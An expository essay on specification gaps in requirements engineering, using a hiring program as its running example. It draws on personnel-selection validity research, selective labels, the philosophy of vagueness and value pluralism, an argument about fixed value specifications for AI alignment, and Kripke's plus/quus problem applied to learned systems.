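Suppose two passengers get in an elevator on the ground floor. One presses 5, the other presses 7, and one of them gets out at floor 3. The elevator should cancel 5 if the first passenger left and 7 if the second did. But the buttons, doors and floor sensors give the same signals in both cases, so the elevator does the same thing in both and handles a request wrongly in at least one.

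A machine could satisfy the new requirement as written by cancelling every request whenever the doors open, but that would strand the passenger who stayed in. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, exclude such tricks by definition. They say an agent (a program, a device or a person) can realise a goal only if it can do so without restricting its behaviour more than the goal demands. Their example is a controller that must switch on a mine pump when the water is high but cannot sense the water. Leaving the pump on for ever would satisfy the goal, but they don't count that as realising it.

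Better programming won't help the lift, because somebody has to change the equipment so that the missing event reaches the machine. Jackson calls this task environment engineering. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes extra sensors that detect whether anyone is in the lift or waiting at a floor. They turn private phenomena into shared ones, though their cost and poor accuracy may outweigh the benefit. These sensors still would not meet the new requirement, because it depends on who got out.

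### Fixing what the words refer to

The deduction also depends on what its terms refer to. Jackson fixes this with designations, each of which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising the thing in the world. One of his examples is:

Mother(*x*, *y*) ≈ *x* is the genetic mother of *y*.

If the rule were only "*x* is the mother of *y*", readers would not know whether to include stepmothers and adoptive mothers. "Natural mother" would be unclear in cases of surrogacy. Even "genetic mother" might fail one day, if a child could inherit genes from several mothers.

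Some everyday words are too vague to designate at all. In an airline's software, "flight" is one example, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight or whether two planes can fly one flight between them. Jackson advises designating only what people can recognise reliably, such as planes, take-offs and landings, and defining other terms from these. A "trip" can then be defined as a take-off together with the same plane's next landing.

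Engineers have built computers to avoid this problem. Whether someone has hit a key is not in doubt, whereas there can be doubt about whether one car has hit another in traffic. Outside the machine, people use words like "sale" and "payment" in different senses, and any general statement may have an unlimited number of exceptions, because endless considerations could bear on it. A designation therefore has to be good enough for the system at hand. "*b* is a bird" might do for software about a children's zoo, but not for software about evolution. However careful the deduction, the claim that a system meets its requirement can be no more accurate than the designations it relies on.

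A mistake of this kind contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. Operators needed to know the valve's position, but the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved it. Jackson argues that the mistake was easy to make because "shut" had no explicit designation.

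He also warns against confusing definitions with claims. A warehouse can define its expected stock as everything received minus everything sent out. This definition cannot be false, but we can't learn from it what is on the shelves. The actual stock needs its own designation, and "the actual stock equals the expected stock" is a claim about the world, which a single theft would make false. Similarly, an office could define "the best candidate" as the applicant who scores highest on some formula, but this would not establish that the person would do the job well.

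### Dividing a goal among agents

The formula tests a specification that somebody has already proposed, and goal refinement is a way to find one. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde describes starting from a goal and repeatedly asking how to meet it. Each answer replaces the goal with subgoals that together suffice to meet it, and the process stops when every subgoal can be assigned to a single agent. Asking why identifies the purpose behind a goal and may reveal other ways to serve that purpose. Programmers must build software that meets the subgoals assigned to it. The subgoals assigned to people or devices become assumptions, which the software cannot enforce.

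Letier and van Lamsweerde apply the method to ambulance dispatching in London. The goal is that within three minutes of every urgent call, an available ambulance that can reach the incident within 11 minutes should be on its way. The dispatching software can't realise this goal because it can't observe where the incident is or which ambulances are free, it can't make a crew set off, and there may be no ambulance near enough.

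Refinement deals with each obstacle in turn. A control assistant enters the location of the incident on a form, the software picks an ambulance and issues an order, and the crew obeys it. Somebody must keep the records of ambulances accurate, and there must always be a free ambulance within 11 minutes of every location. Given a form, the software only has to choose an ambulance that is free and near enough according to the records. If the records are wrong, it can meet this requirement and still send an ambulance that is busy or too far away.

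### The formula applied to hiring

Suppose the manager settles for a simpler goal than hiring the best candidate, and only wants the person hired to pass a review at the end of the first year. This goal is *R*. The machine receives a pile of files and returns a name.

Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealisable by an agent if and only if at least one of five conditions holds. With no deadline for filling the job, the hiring goal meets all five.

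| Condition | In hiring |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot observe something the goal depends on | The files don't contain anyone's performance in the job |
| The agent cannot control something the goal constrains | The machine returns a name, but the office makes the offer and the applicant accepts or refuses it |
| The goal refers to the future | The right name today depends on a review next year |
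| Circumstances can make the goal impossible | Nobody in the pile would pass the review |
| The agent can postpone the goal for ever | The machine could always wait for more applications |

A deadline removes the last obstacle, and assumptions have to make up for the rest. Let *S* be "by Friday, return the name of an applicant with the highest skills-test result in the pile". A clerk can check this easily. To deduce *R*, the office could assume that:

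- *E*1: each file records the result that the applicant really achieved;
- *E*2: the office offers the job to the person the machine names, and that person accepts;
- *E*3: in every pile, an applicant with the highest result would pass the review if hired.

*S* and *E*1 imply that the machine names an applicant who really achieved the highest result. *E*2 implies that this person gets the job, and *E*3 implies that they pass the review.

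Only *E*3 connects the files with performance. Without it, Ada might pass the review and Ben might fail, or the reverse, and the same two files would be consistent with either. To put this generally, let *w* stand for everything that affects the outcome and that the machine does not control, and let *x*(*w*) be the pile of files that *w* produces. A name *y* is safe for a pile *x* when:

for every *w* that *E* allows with *x*(*w*) = *x*, returning *y* makes *R* true.

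If *E* allows both possibilities for Ada and Ben, no name is safe. With *E*3 and a higher result for Ada, she would pass in every remaining possibility, so her name is safe.

Each extra assumption rules out some possibilities and can add safe names but never remove them, so an office can always make the deduction work by assuming more. If *E* contradicts itself, no possibilities remain and every name counts as safe, which is why van Lamsweerde requires the assumptions to be consistent. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) lists three things that may be wrong when a deduction fails: the requirement is unreasonable, the system doesn't do enough, or the engineers aren't assuming enough. The third diagnosis can be abused, because an office that assumed "whoever the machine names will pass the review" could deduce *R* even for a program that picked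 names at random.

### When an assumption is false

Aircraft designers have faced the same problem. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the ground but is especially dangerous in the air, so the requirement is to enable it exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The control software cannot detect this motion directly, so in Easterbrook's simplified version, the specification is to enable reverse thrust exactly when pulses arrive from sensors on the wheels. Satisfying this specification meets the requirement, assuming that pulses arrive exactly when the wheels turn and that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

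On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the touchdown, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft overshot the runway and caught fire, and two people died. The accident had several causes, but even a program that followed the simplified specification exactly would have withheld reverse thrust, because the second assumption was false.

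The hiring program can fail in the same way. Suppose the test answers leak and an applicant who has seen them gets the highest result. The file records this result accurately, so the machine names that applicant. The office hires them, and they fail the review. The program satisfied *S*, so comparing its output with the files would reveal no error.

Easterbrook distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether the program satisfies *S*, and whether *R* follows from *S* and *E*. If people write everything down precisely enough, the results don't depend on anyone's opinion. Validation checks whether *R* and *E* are right about the world, and people may disagree about that.

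Using the machine can also make an assumption false. Jackson says that *E* must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in operation, and that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For example, applicants who learn that the office hires on test results will practise for the test, so *E*3 might have been true of last year's applicants but become false because the office installed the machine.

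Few managers would believe *E*3 as it stands. A more credible assumption is that the top scorer would pass the review in, say, 70% of piles, though the real figure would have to come from evidence. If *E*1 and *E*2 each hold in 95% of piles, the office can be sure of *R* in only 60% of piles, because the exceptions to the three assumptions might all fall in different piles. Van Lamsweerde notes that requirements of the form "in at least X% of the cases" make these arguments much more complicated, and that engineers have little support for handling them.

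Engineers can sometimes redesign a system so that it depends on fewer assumptions. Traffic lights that never show green in both directions prevent collisions only if drivers obey them. Godfrey and colleagues suggest, not too seriously, steel walls that pop up on red to stop drivers who don't. An office could give every applicant a trial week and add the results to the files. The machine's input would then include some of their performance, but *E* would still have to connect a good week with a good year.

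The separation between *R* and *S* has critics. Easterbrook notes that many authors and a widely used engineering standard do not distinguish the two. In 1989 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called a specification a "firewall" between two questions: whether a machine that meets it is the one people want, and how to build such a machine. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, replies that the firewall fails for systems that act on the physical world, because software and surroundings influence each other continually and no intelligible formal specification can cleanly separate their behaviour. This qualifies his earlier view that a specification lets programmers work without mentioning the environment. The firewall does hold for the hiring machine, because it reads one pile and returns one name, but the new employee can still fail the review.

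The specification gap in this example comes from missing knowledge about the world. The manager has stated *R* clearly, *S* is precise, and the program satisfies *S*, but the outcome depends on whether *E* is true. Rewriting *S* would help only if someone knew more about how files relate to performance. The program uses no learning, and a programmer could write it by hand in a few lines. A learned system might choose better from the files, but only if their contents were related to how people do in the job.

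The manager also made the task easier by replacing "the best candidate" with "a candidate who passes the review". The office can use the review to tell whether the person it hired is a success, but not to compare that person with the applicants it turned down.

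## Why "choose the best candidate" has no specification

The argument that "choose the best candidate" has no specification rests on five premises:

1. "Best" combines several qualities, and nobody has agreed how much each one counts.
2. An applicant's file does not determine how well they would do the job.
3. Competent assessors disagree about the same applicants.
4. Nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done.
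5. New kinds of applicant and application keep arising.

According to the argument, if all this is true, then the manager's wishes do not determine, for every pile and every name, whether the name is acceptable. Premises about what people know or observe cannot establish this by themselves, because a specification can exist even if nobody can write it down or check a name against it.

### Skill and teamwork

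Suppose the office scores its applicants out of 100 on two qualities.

| | Skill | Teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90 | 60 |
| Ben | 70 | 85 |
| Cho | 80 | 74 |

Let *w* be the weight of skill, between 0 and 1, and give teamwork the remaining 1 − *w*. The totals are:

- Ada: 90*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 30*w*
- Ben: 70*w* + 85(1 − *w*) = 85 − 15*w*
- Cho: 80*w* + 74(1 − *w*) = 74 + 6*w*

Ben and Cho tie when 85 − 15*w* = 74 + 6*w*, which gives *w* = 11/21, or about 0.52. Cho and Ada tie when 74 + 6*w* = 60 + 30*w*, which gives *w* = 14/24, or about 0.58. So Ben scores highest when *w* is below 0.52, Cho when it is between 0.52 and 0.58, and Ada when it is above 0.58. If a manager thinks only that skill matters about as much as teamwork, or perhaps a little more, any of the three could be the best candidate.

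Even exact weights don't determine who is best unless the scoring scale is also specified. With equal weights, Ben beats Cho by half a point. If the office marks teamwork out of 50 instead and halves everyone's score to match, Ada wins with the same weights, because halving the teamwork scores also halves their influence on the total.

The manager may not want a weighted sum. Multiplying the two scores puts Ben first, comparing candidates by their weaker score puts Cho first, and comparing them by skill, with teamwork only to break ties, puts Ada first. Some of these rules can select a candidate that no weight would. If Cho's scores were 78 and 72, no value of *w* would put Cho first, but the weaker-score rule still would.

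None of the rules would choose Dee, who scores 75 for skill and 70 for teamwork, because Cho scores higher on both. The manager's wishes therefore settle part of *S* by ruling out Dee, but they do not determine which of the other three to choose.

### How well files predict performance

Psychologists who study hiring measure how well a selection method predicts job performance with a validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores on the method and their performance in the job, usually as rated by a supervisor. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. For more than twenty years, the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the pooled results of many studies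 and concluded that the field had substantially overestimated many of these figures.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side. The last column below converts each new estimate *r* into the chance that, of two random applicants, the one with the higher score would do the job better. This chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π if scores and performance jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

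| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
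| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

A coin toss would put two applicants in the right order 50% of the time. Years of experience, which almost every application mentions, does barely better. These figures are also averages, and results vary a lot between workplaces. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of coefficients run from 0.18 to 0.66, so an office that adopts them might get the order right 56% of the time or 73% of the time.

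Much of the drop since 1998 comes from a dispute about one correction. Researchers can measure job performance only for people who have the job. If a firm hired those people for their high test scores, their scores cover a narrower range than the applicants' did. This lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. When a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the adjustment is 67%. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested existing employees who had been hired in some other way, and for those studies the right adjustment is usually below 10%. Earlier reviews applied the large adjustment to both kinds of study.

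Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking flawed and misleading. They object that it compares some coefficients that include the adjustment with others that don't, so a difference between two methods may come from the statistics rather than the methods themselves. They also object to ranking a method, such as an interview, against a trait, such as cognitive ability, since an interview can itself measure ability. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these complaints are unrelated to their principle of making no adjustment without a sound basis for estimating its size.

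The dispute matters more to an office choosing between a test and an interview than to whether a file determines the best candidate. Even at the old value of 0.51, the higher scorer of two would be the better worker only 67% of the time. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total, and puts the coefficient for cognitive ability lower, at 0.22.

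A different objection, from *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, is that actual performance explains only a small part of the variation in supervisors' ratings, so even excellent predictors of performance look poor. The published coefficients allow for random disagreement between supervisors, but not for supervisors' consistent errors. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may be deficient. If so, the tests are better than the table suggests, but the office can't rely on its ratings to find out who did best.

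Sackett and colleagues estimate that combining six methods raises the correlation to 0.61, which corresponds to ranking 71% of pairs of candidates in the right order. Even with a very full file on each candidate, almost three pairs in ten would be in the wrong order.

None of this shows that a specification doesn't exist. An office could accept a name *y* for a pile *x* when nobody else in the pile has a higher expected performance, given everything in *x*:

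E[*P*(*y*) | *x*] ≥ E[*P*(*z*) | *x*] for every applicant *z* in *x*,

where *P* is performance in the job. Given *P* and the statistical facts that link files to performance, this condition defines a relation, whether or not anyone knows all the facts. It will sometimes accept a person who turns out badly, just as a sensible bet sometimes loses.

But somebody has to define *P*. Sackett and colleagues point out that the meaning of "overall performance" is often unclear in studies. It may include doing the assigned tasks, helping colleagues and refraining from harmful behaviour, and many studies do not record which of these the supervisors were rating. It may also mean a person's best work or their usual work. In a US Army project of the 1980s, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off the steps. Most people try hard when they are watched for a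 short time, so such a test measures what they can do rather than what they normally do.

Once the office has fixed *P*, it can use statistics to weight the interviews and tests. Cognitive ability gets the largest weight of six methods (0.40) with validity coefficients published in 2011, but the fourth largest (0.23) with the revised figures. But these weights are for predicting *P*, and no amount of data on prediction can determine how much helpfulness is worth to an office compared with speed.

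Employers also care about things other than performance. Cognitive tests show a larger average gap between Black and White test-takers than any other method Sackett and colleagues compare, about 0.79 standard deviations. Dropping the test from the six-method combination lowers the combination's coefficient from 0.61 to 0.56, whereas the older figures implied a fall from 0.66 to 0.46. Sackett and colleagues note that some organisations might judge that the test harms diversity more than it helps prediction. The new research reduces the estimated loss of predictive power from leaving the test out, but each organisation still has to decide whether to accept that loss.

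### Why assessors disagree

If experts shared a clear meaning of "best", they should mostly agree in easy cases. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) includes a very easy comparison. Experts saw a job description and two versions of a résumé that differed in one highlighted item. The edited version either lacked a required qualification or had an extra one that the employer preferred. The experts leaned toward the expected version more often than chance would explain, but the correlation between their answers and the expected ones was only 0.561.

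In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), three annotators used the same guidelines to score how well a candidate's skills fitted a job brief, for 80 pairs of brief and candidate. On average, two annotators agreed on whether a candidate was relevant 81% of the time. A language model's judgments matched the annotators' 85% of the time, and the dataset uses the model's scores as the right answers. This is good evidence that the model can replace a typical annotator, but weaker evidence that its scores are right, because the annotators disagreed among themselves and the comparison can't show which of them was right.

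*Employment Interview Reliability* pools 125 estimates covering more than 32,000 people. The correlation between interviewers' scores is 0.74 when they sit on the same panel and 0.44 when they hold separate interviews. By the formula used earlier, two panel members would put a random pair of applicants in the same order about 77% of the time, and two people interviewing separately about 65%. Separate interviewers hear different answers on different days, which probably explains part of the gap.

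Even supervisors who have watched people do the job don't fully agree on how well they do it. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) finds an average correlation of 0.65 between supervisors' ratings of the same employees. The correlation is 0.68 for ordinary jobs and 0.57 for managerial ones.

We can't tell from these figures whether assessors disagree because they see different things or because they want different things. If two managers agree on every score in the table for Ada, Ben and Cho, but one gives skill a weight of 0.5 and the other 0.6, one will name Ben and the other Ada.

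The difference matters because offices often settle disagreements by averaging scores. Averaging helps when assessors disagree because each makes random mistakes, since the average of many scores is closer to the truth than most of the individual scores. When they disagree about weights, the average is only a compromise. Averaging those two managers' totals is the same as giving skill a weight of 0.55, and Cho wins even though neither manager ranked Cho first.

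### The applicants nobody hired

An office cannot rely on experience to show who the best candidates were because, as Chen, Li and Mao (2023) write in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, "a candidate's job performance cannot be observed if the candidate is not hired." Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The same problem is behind the dispute about validity coefficients, because the adjustment for a narrow range of scores is meant to estimate what a study would have found if its sample had included all the applicants.

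*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares ways of screening résumés, using a firm's past records. The records describe every applicant, but they show offers and hires only for those the firm interviewed. If an algorithm picks someone the firm rejected without an interview, the records cannot show whether that was a good choice.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) represents the problem as *Y* = *ZY*\*. In hiring, *Y*\* is how the applicant would do in the job, *Z* is 1 if the office hires them and 0 if not, and *Y* is what the office records. When *Z* is 0, *Y* is 0 however well the applicant would have done.

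Suppose an office has hired 20 of its last 100 applicants, and 15 of the 20 passed the review. Without further assumptions, the share of all 100 who would have passed could be anything from 15% to 95%, because the 80 rejected applicants might all have failed or all have passed. To get a single figure, the office could assume that hired and rejected applicants with similar files would have done equally well on average. It would also need to have hired some applicants with every kind of file, because an office that has never hired anyone without a degree, for example, has no evidence of how such applicants would do.

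The assumption about similar files fails if interviewers rejected people for something the files leave out, such as a rude remark. Chen and colleagues therefore consider firms with recruiters who apply different standards. If applications are assigned to recruiters at random, a lenient recruiter will hire some people whom a strict one would have rejected, and their performance is evidence about the people the strict recruiter did reject. However, Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong.

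A large employer could also hire some applicants partly to learn how people like them perform. That would show which kinds of applicant tend to succeed, but not whether Ben would have done better than Ada in the job Ada got.

This premise is well supported, but it concerns the oracle, not the specification. There is presumably a fact about whether Ben would have passed the review, even if nobody will ever learn it. The practical problem is still serious, because a system that learns from past hires, as Amazon's résumé tool did, has no record of which rejections were mistakes.

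### New kinds of application

Employers now receive applications written with the help of AI. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), annotators compared two summaries of the same résumé without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They rated qualities such as clarity and conciseness, and picked the summary that represented the résumé better. Because two summaries of the same career can differ in quality, an employer that used to treat a clear application as a sign of a careful worker has to decide how much weight to give clarity.

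Jobs change too. Sackett and colleagues report a suggestion that cognitive tests predict performance less well this century because employers now have a broader idea of good performance, as manufacturing has shrunk and teamwork has grown. If that is right, the tests predict less well partly because supervisors now mean something different when they call someone good at the job.

A specification can cover kinds of cases that nobody anticipated. "Sorted by date" applies to any application with a date, even one that arrives by a means not yet invented. "Best" is harder to extend to new cases because doing so requires a fresh judgement about what matters. The fifth premise therefore depends on the first. If the office had settled what it values and how much, it could assess a new kind of application by the same standard.

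### Unknown, indeterminate or undecided

When the manager cannot say whether Ada or Ben is better, there are three possible explanations. There may be a right answer that nobody knows. The question may be indeterminate, with no right answer. Or there may be no right answer until someone with the authority to decide makes a choice.

Philosophers of vagueness have argued about similar cases, such as how many grains of sand make a heap. Timothy Williamson holds that there is an exact number and that we cannot know it. Applied to hiring, his view implies that "best" as the manager uses it gives skill a definite weight, so a specification exists. But it is hard to say what could make the weight 0.52 rather than 0.53, since nothing the manager has thought or done seems precise enough.

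Another approach, supervaluationism, considers every reasonable way of making a vague word precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose every weight from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a reasonable reading of "best". Then "Dee is not the best" is true, and so is "the best is Ada, Ben or Cho". But "Ada is the best" is neither true nor false, and the same goes for Ben and Cho. A specification that accepted only a candidate who is best on every reading would accept nobody from this pile, so it would be infeasible.

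Even if "best" were defined precisely, there may be no best candidate. Isaiah Berlin argued that some human values have no common measure, so choosing between them means giving up something important either way. Ruth Chang has used a test that can be applied to the table. Suppose the manager thinks that neither Ada nor Ben is better. If they were exactly equal, one more point for skill would make Ada better. Yet the manager may still not think Ada is better when her skill score rises to 91. Chang concludes that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par".

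The test isn't decisive. Someone who believes in a hidden right answer can say that the manager doesn't know which candidate is better in either comparison. A supervaluationist can point out that the extra point only lowers the weight at which Ada overtakes Ben from about 0.56 to about 0.54, so reasonable readings still rank the two differently. Both replies explain the manager's hesitation without positing a new relation between candidates.

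Chang also thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can gain a reason to prefer one by committing to it. This is close to the third diagnosis. A manager who decides that this office will put teamwork first is making Ben the best candidate, not reporting an existing fact about who is best.

If the answer is unknown, the office should gather evidence. If it is indeterminate, more evidence won't help, and the office may take any of the remaining candidates. If it is undecided, somebody has to choose and tell the others. Several of the premises plainly describe unknown answers, since more data would reduce the errors in predicting performance and better records would reduce some of the disagreement between interviewers. The choice of weights looks indeterminate or undecided, because a manager could know exactly how Ada and Ben would perform and still not know whom to prefer.

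Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe aligning an AI system as working out one's own goals, then conveying them to the system, then getting it to act on them. They write that people's goals are often amorphous, or easy to grasp intuitively but hard to express. They also note that fully specified goals in a given environment determine what an agent will do, except where there are ties. So if the manager's goals don't determine which candidate to choose, and the candidates aren't tied, those goals are not fully specified, and a system cannot solve this by reading the instruction more carefully.

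### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a broader argument that no fixed statement of human values is enough to keep a highly capable AI system aligned as its powers and surroundings change. It combines three philosophical problems:

- **The is-ought gap.** Facts about what people do cannot establish what they ought to do. A record that the office hired Ada looks the same whether the manager thought hard about it, was in a hurry or was doing a friend a favour.
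- **Value pluralism.** This is Berlin's claim that some values have no common measure. In Spizzirri's reading, the right weights are not merely unknown, because there are none to know.
- **The extended frame problem.** A fixed statement of values will stop fitting the world as the AI system changes it. For example, "transparency" might once have meant giving clear explanations. When a system can give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer, the word covers two different things, and the original statement doesn't distinguish them.

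Researchers have proposed ways around each problem, but Spizzirri argues that the known ones undermine one another. For instance, a system can respect plural values by keeping every option that no other option beats on every criterion, which would eliminate only Dee and leave Ada, Ben and Cho. But the system must eventually name one person. According to Spizzirri, it can do so only by using a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a human every time, which is impractical at scale and again relies on what people happen to choose.

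Spizzirri objects to "closure", when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs, not to specifications in general. Closed specifications are often adequate for tools that do a limited task under outside supervision, such as a hiring program that reads one pile of applications and returns one name. Spizzirri does not claim to have proved that every closed specification must fail.

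Closure explains the fifth premise well, since an office that never revised its definition of a good application would soon be using one that didn't account for AI-written résumés. But it doesn't explain the first premise. An office that reviews its definition every January still has to choose between Ada and Ben this Friday, and the same three ways of choosing are available. The manager changes the definition because it gave an answer that seemed wrong, and that judgement also draws on the same unsettled wishes.

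Spizzirri also goes too far in saying that choosing arbitrarily means giving up the claim that the system is aligned. If Ada and Ben are both acceptable, naming either one does what the manager wants. His objection is stronger when a system makes the same kind of choice many times. A program that always favoured skill in such cases would fill the office with people like Ada, and the manager might never have chosen a staff like that.

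### What an employer can still specify

A specification can accept more than one answer. For the pile with Dee in it, *S* can accept Ada, Ben and Cho and reject Dee. A specification also doesn't require a common measure of value. Korinek and Balwit note that some preferences fit no utility function, meaning no formula that ranks outcomes by giving each one a number. "Skill first, with teamwork only to break ties" is an example if the scores can take any value on a continuous scale, yet it is a clear rule for hiring. So even if Berlin is right and no formula captures what people value, a relation *S* may still exist.

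A drawback of a tolerant relation is that it may exclude very few people. Suppose ten applicants have scores on two unrelated qualities. On average, about three will be unbeaten, meaning that no other applicant is ahead of them on every quality. With five unrelated qualities, about eight will be unbeaten. The number is lower when the qualities tend to go together, but a specification that rejects only applicants who are behind a single rival on every quality will often leave the manager with most of them. The limits of tolerance may also be vague. If weights from 0.5 to 0.6 are reasonable, it is hard to say why 0.61 is not.

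An employer can also stipulate a definition, such as "The best candidate is the one with the highest total when skill counts for 55% and teamwork for 45%." This is a complete specification for piles of applications that include scores, and it selects Cho. The employer is entitled to set the weights because it is largely up to the employer to decide what the job is for.

We can tell whether the formula captures what the employer wanted by how the manager reacts when it selects someone they find plainly unsuitable. If the manager accepts the result, the formula was the definition of "best." Most managers would probably change the formula instead, which would show that it was a proxy for something else and that the specification gap was still there.

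The last reply is that a goal can make sense without exact boundaries, as long as the world has roughly the pattern the goal presupposes. Suppose a farmer wants a new hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. This presupposes that the hens form an order in which each pecks only those below it. Real flocks come close to this, and the goal still makes sense despite an occasional exception. But if the flock were full of cycles, in which one hen pecks a second, the second pecks a third and the third pecks the first, there would be no third place for the new hen to take.

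An old thought experiment illustrates the same point about categories. A factory worker sorts "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and furry, from "rubes", which are red, cubic and smooth. A few bleggs are purple and a few rubes have fur, but the job still makes sense because nearly every object clearly belongs to one of the two groups. If the objects varied evenly from one extreme to the other, the worker could choose a cut-off, but it would not mark a real division between kinds of thing.

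Hiring partly fits this pattern. Interviewers agree more than they would by chance, and their scores somewhat predict performance, so "better candidate" has some meaning. But candidates' qualities are only loosely correlated. In the figures Sackett and colleagues collected, cognitive ability correlates with other selection measures at about 0.50 at most, and with personality at around 0.10 on average. Applicants are therefore much harder to put in a single order than hens in a flock.

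The pattern is weakest for comparing finalists, which is where the manager most needs it. Telling a strong applicant from a hopeless one is as easy as telling an ordinary blegg from an ordinary rube, but the finalists are all strong, and in different ways. Majority preferences among them can even form a cycle. Suppose three managers rank the finalists Ada, Ben, Cho; Ben, Cho, Ada; and Cho, Ada, Ben. Two of the three prefer Ada to Ben, two prefer Ben to Cho, and two prefer Cho to Ada, so a majority would prefer someone else to whichever finalist the office picked.

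An office in this position can try to create the missing ranking, for instance by getting the managers to agree on weights before they read the files. Or it can reconsider why it wanted the best candidate. If it advertised the job because work was piling up, and any of the three could do that work well, it can hire any of them.

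## What training examples specify and what they leave open

An office that can't define "best" can still mark old applications "interview" or "reject" and train a system on them. This training set is a partial specification in the form of a table. Any application not in the table is outside dom(*S*), so a system that gave the marked answer for every old application and rejected all future applicants would satisfy the specification.

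Nobody wants that system. The office wants one that carries on from the examples correctly, and the table doesn't define "correctly".

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the office reduces each application to ten yes-or-no answers, such as whether the applicant has a degree. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible applications. A screening rule assigns a yes or a no to each, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

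Each correct example eliminates the half of the remaining rules that give the opposite answer. After 1,000 different examples, 24 applications are left, and 2^24 = 16,777,216 rules still fit every example. For any one of the 24 applications, exactly half of these rules give a yes and half give a no, so the examples by themselves provide no evidence about which answer is correct.

Longer applications leave more cases open. With 30 questions, there are more than a billion possible applications, and a million examples would leave over 99.9% of them open.

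A learned system still gives answers for the 24, based on preferences built into the learning method, which researchers call inductive biases. For example, a method might consider only rules of the form "accept exactly the applicants with feature *i*". There are ten such rules, and four well-chosen examples are enough to find the right one. If the features are numbered from 1 to 10 in binary, the first example can have exactly those features whose number has a 1 in the first place, the second example those with a 1 in the second place, and so on. The four answers, written as 1 for accept and 0 for reject, then give the feature's number in binary.

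This method needs only four examples because it excludes nearly all possible rules in advance. If the office wants people with either a degree or five years' experience, the method can't learn that rule from any number of examples.

The biases of a neural network are harder to state. They come from the network's design, the training procedure and the random initial values of its parameters, and nobody can work out from these a list of the rules the network tends to learn.

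### Plus and quus

School number puzzles raise the same difficulty. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, ask what comes after 2, 4, 8. Doubling each time gives 16, and alternately adding 2 and 4 gives 10. The formula 1165*n*³ − 6989*n*² + 12814*n* − 6988 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for the first three terms, and its fourth is 7004.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used number series to ask how a rule determines its applications. In 1982 Saul Kripke developed the problem into an argument about addition. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you may always have meant "quus", where:

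*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Quus is a function that matches addition on every sum you have ever done but gives 5 for 68 + 57. Your past sums fit both functions, so they do not show that 125 is the right answer and 5 the wrong one. The same is true of any finite record, because some other rule always fits it but differs from the intended rule on later cases.

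This goes further than the counting example, which concerns what a learner will do next. Kripke asks what makes one continuation correct, given what the speaker meant all along. If neither past use nor anything else about the speaker determines which continuation is correct, there is no fact that the speaker meant plus.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models, with training data in place of past use, and discuss several replies.

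One reply to the sceptic is that you were already disposed to answer 125 before anybody asked. Barman and colleagues object that the sceptic will then ask how you know your disposition was for plus and not quus. This objection is weaker for a computer model, since anyone can enter 68 + 57 and see the output. But a disposition includes mistakes. If a model regularly gets long sums wrong, its disposition matches some odd function that includes the wrong answers, and we would need a separate standard to call them errors.

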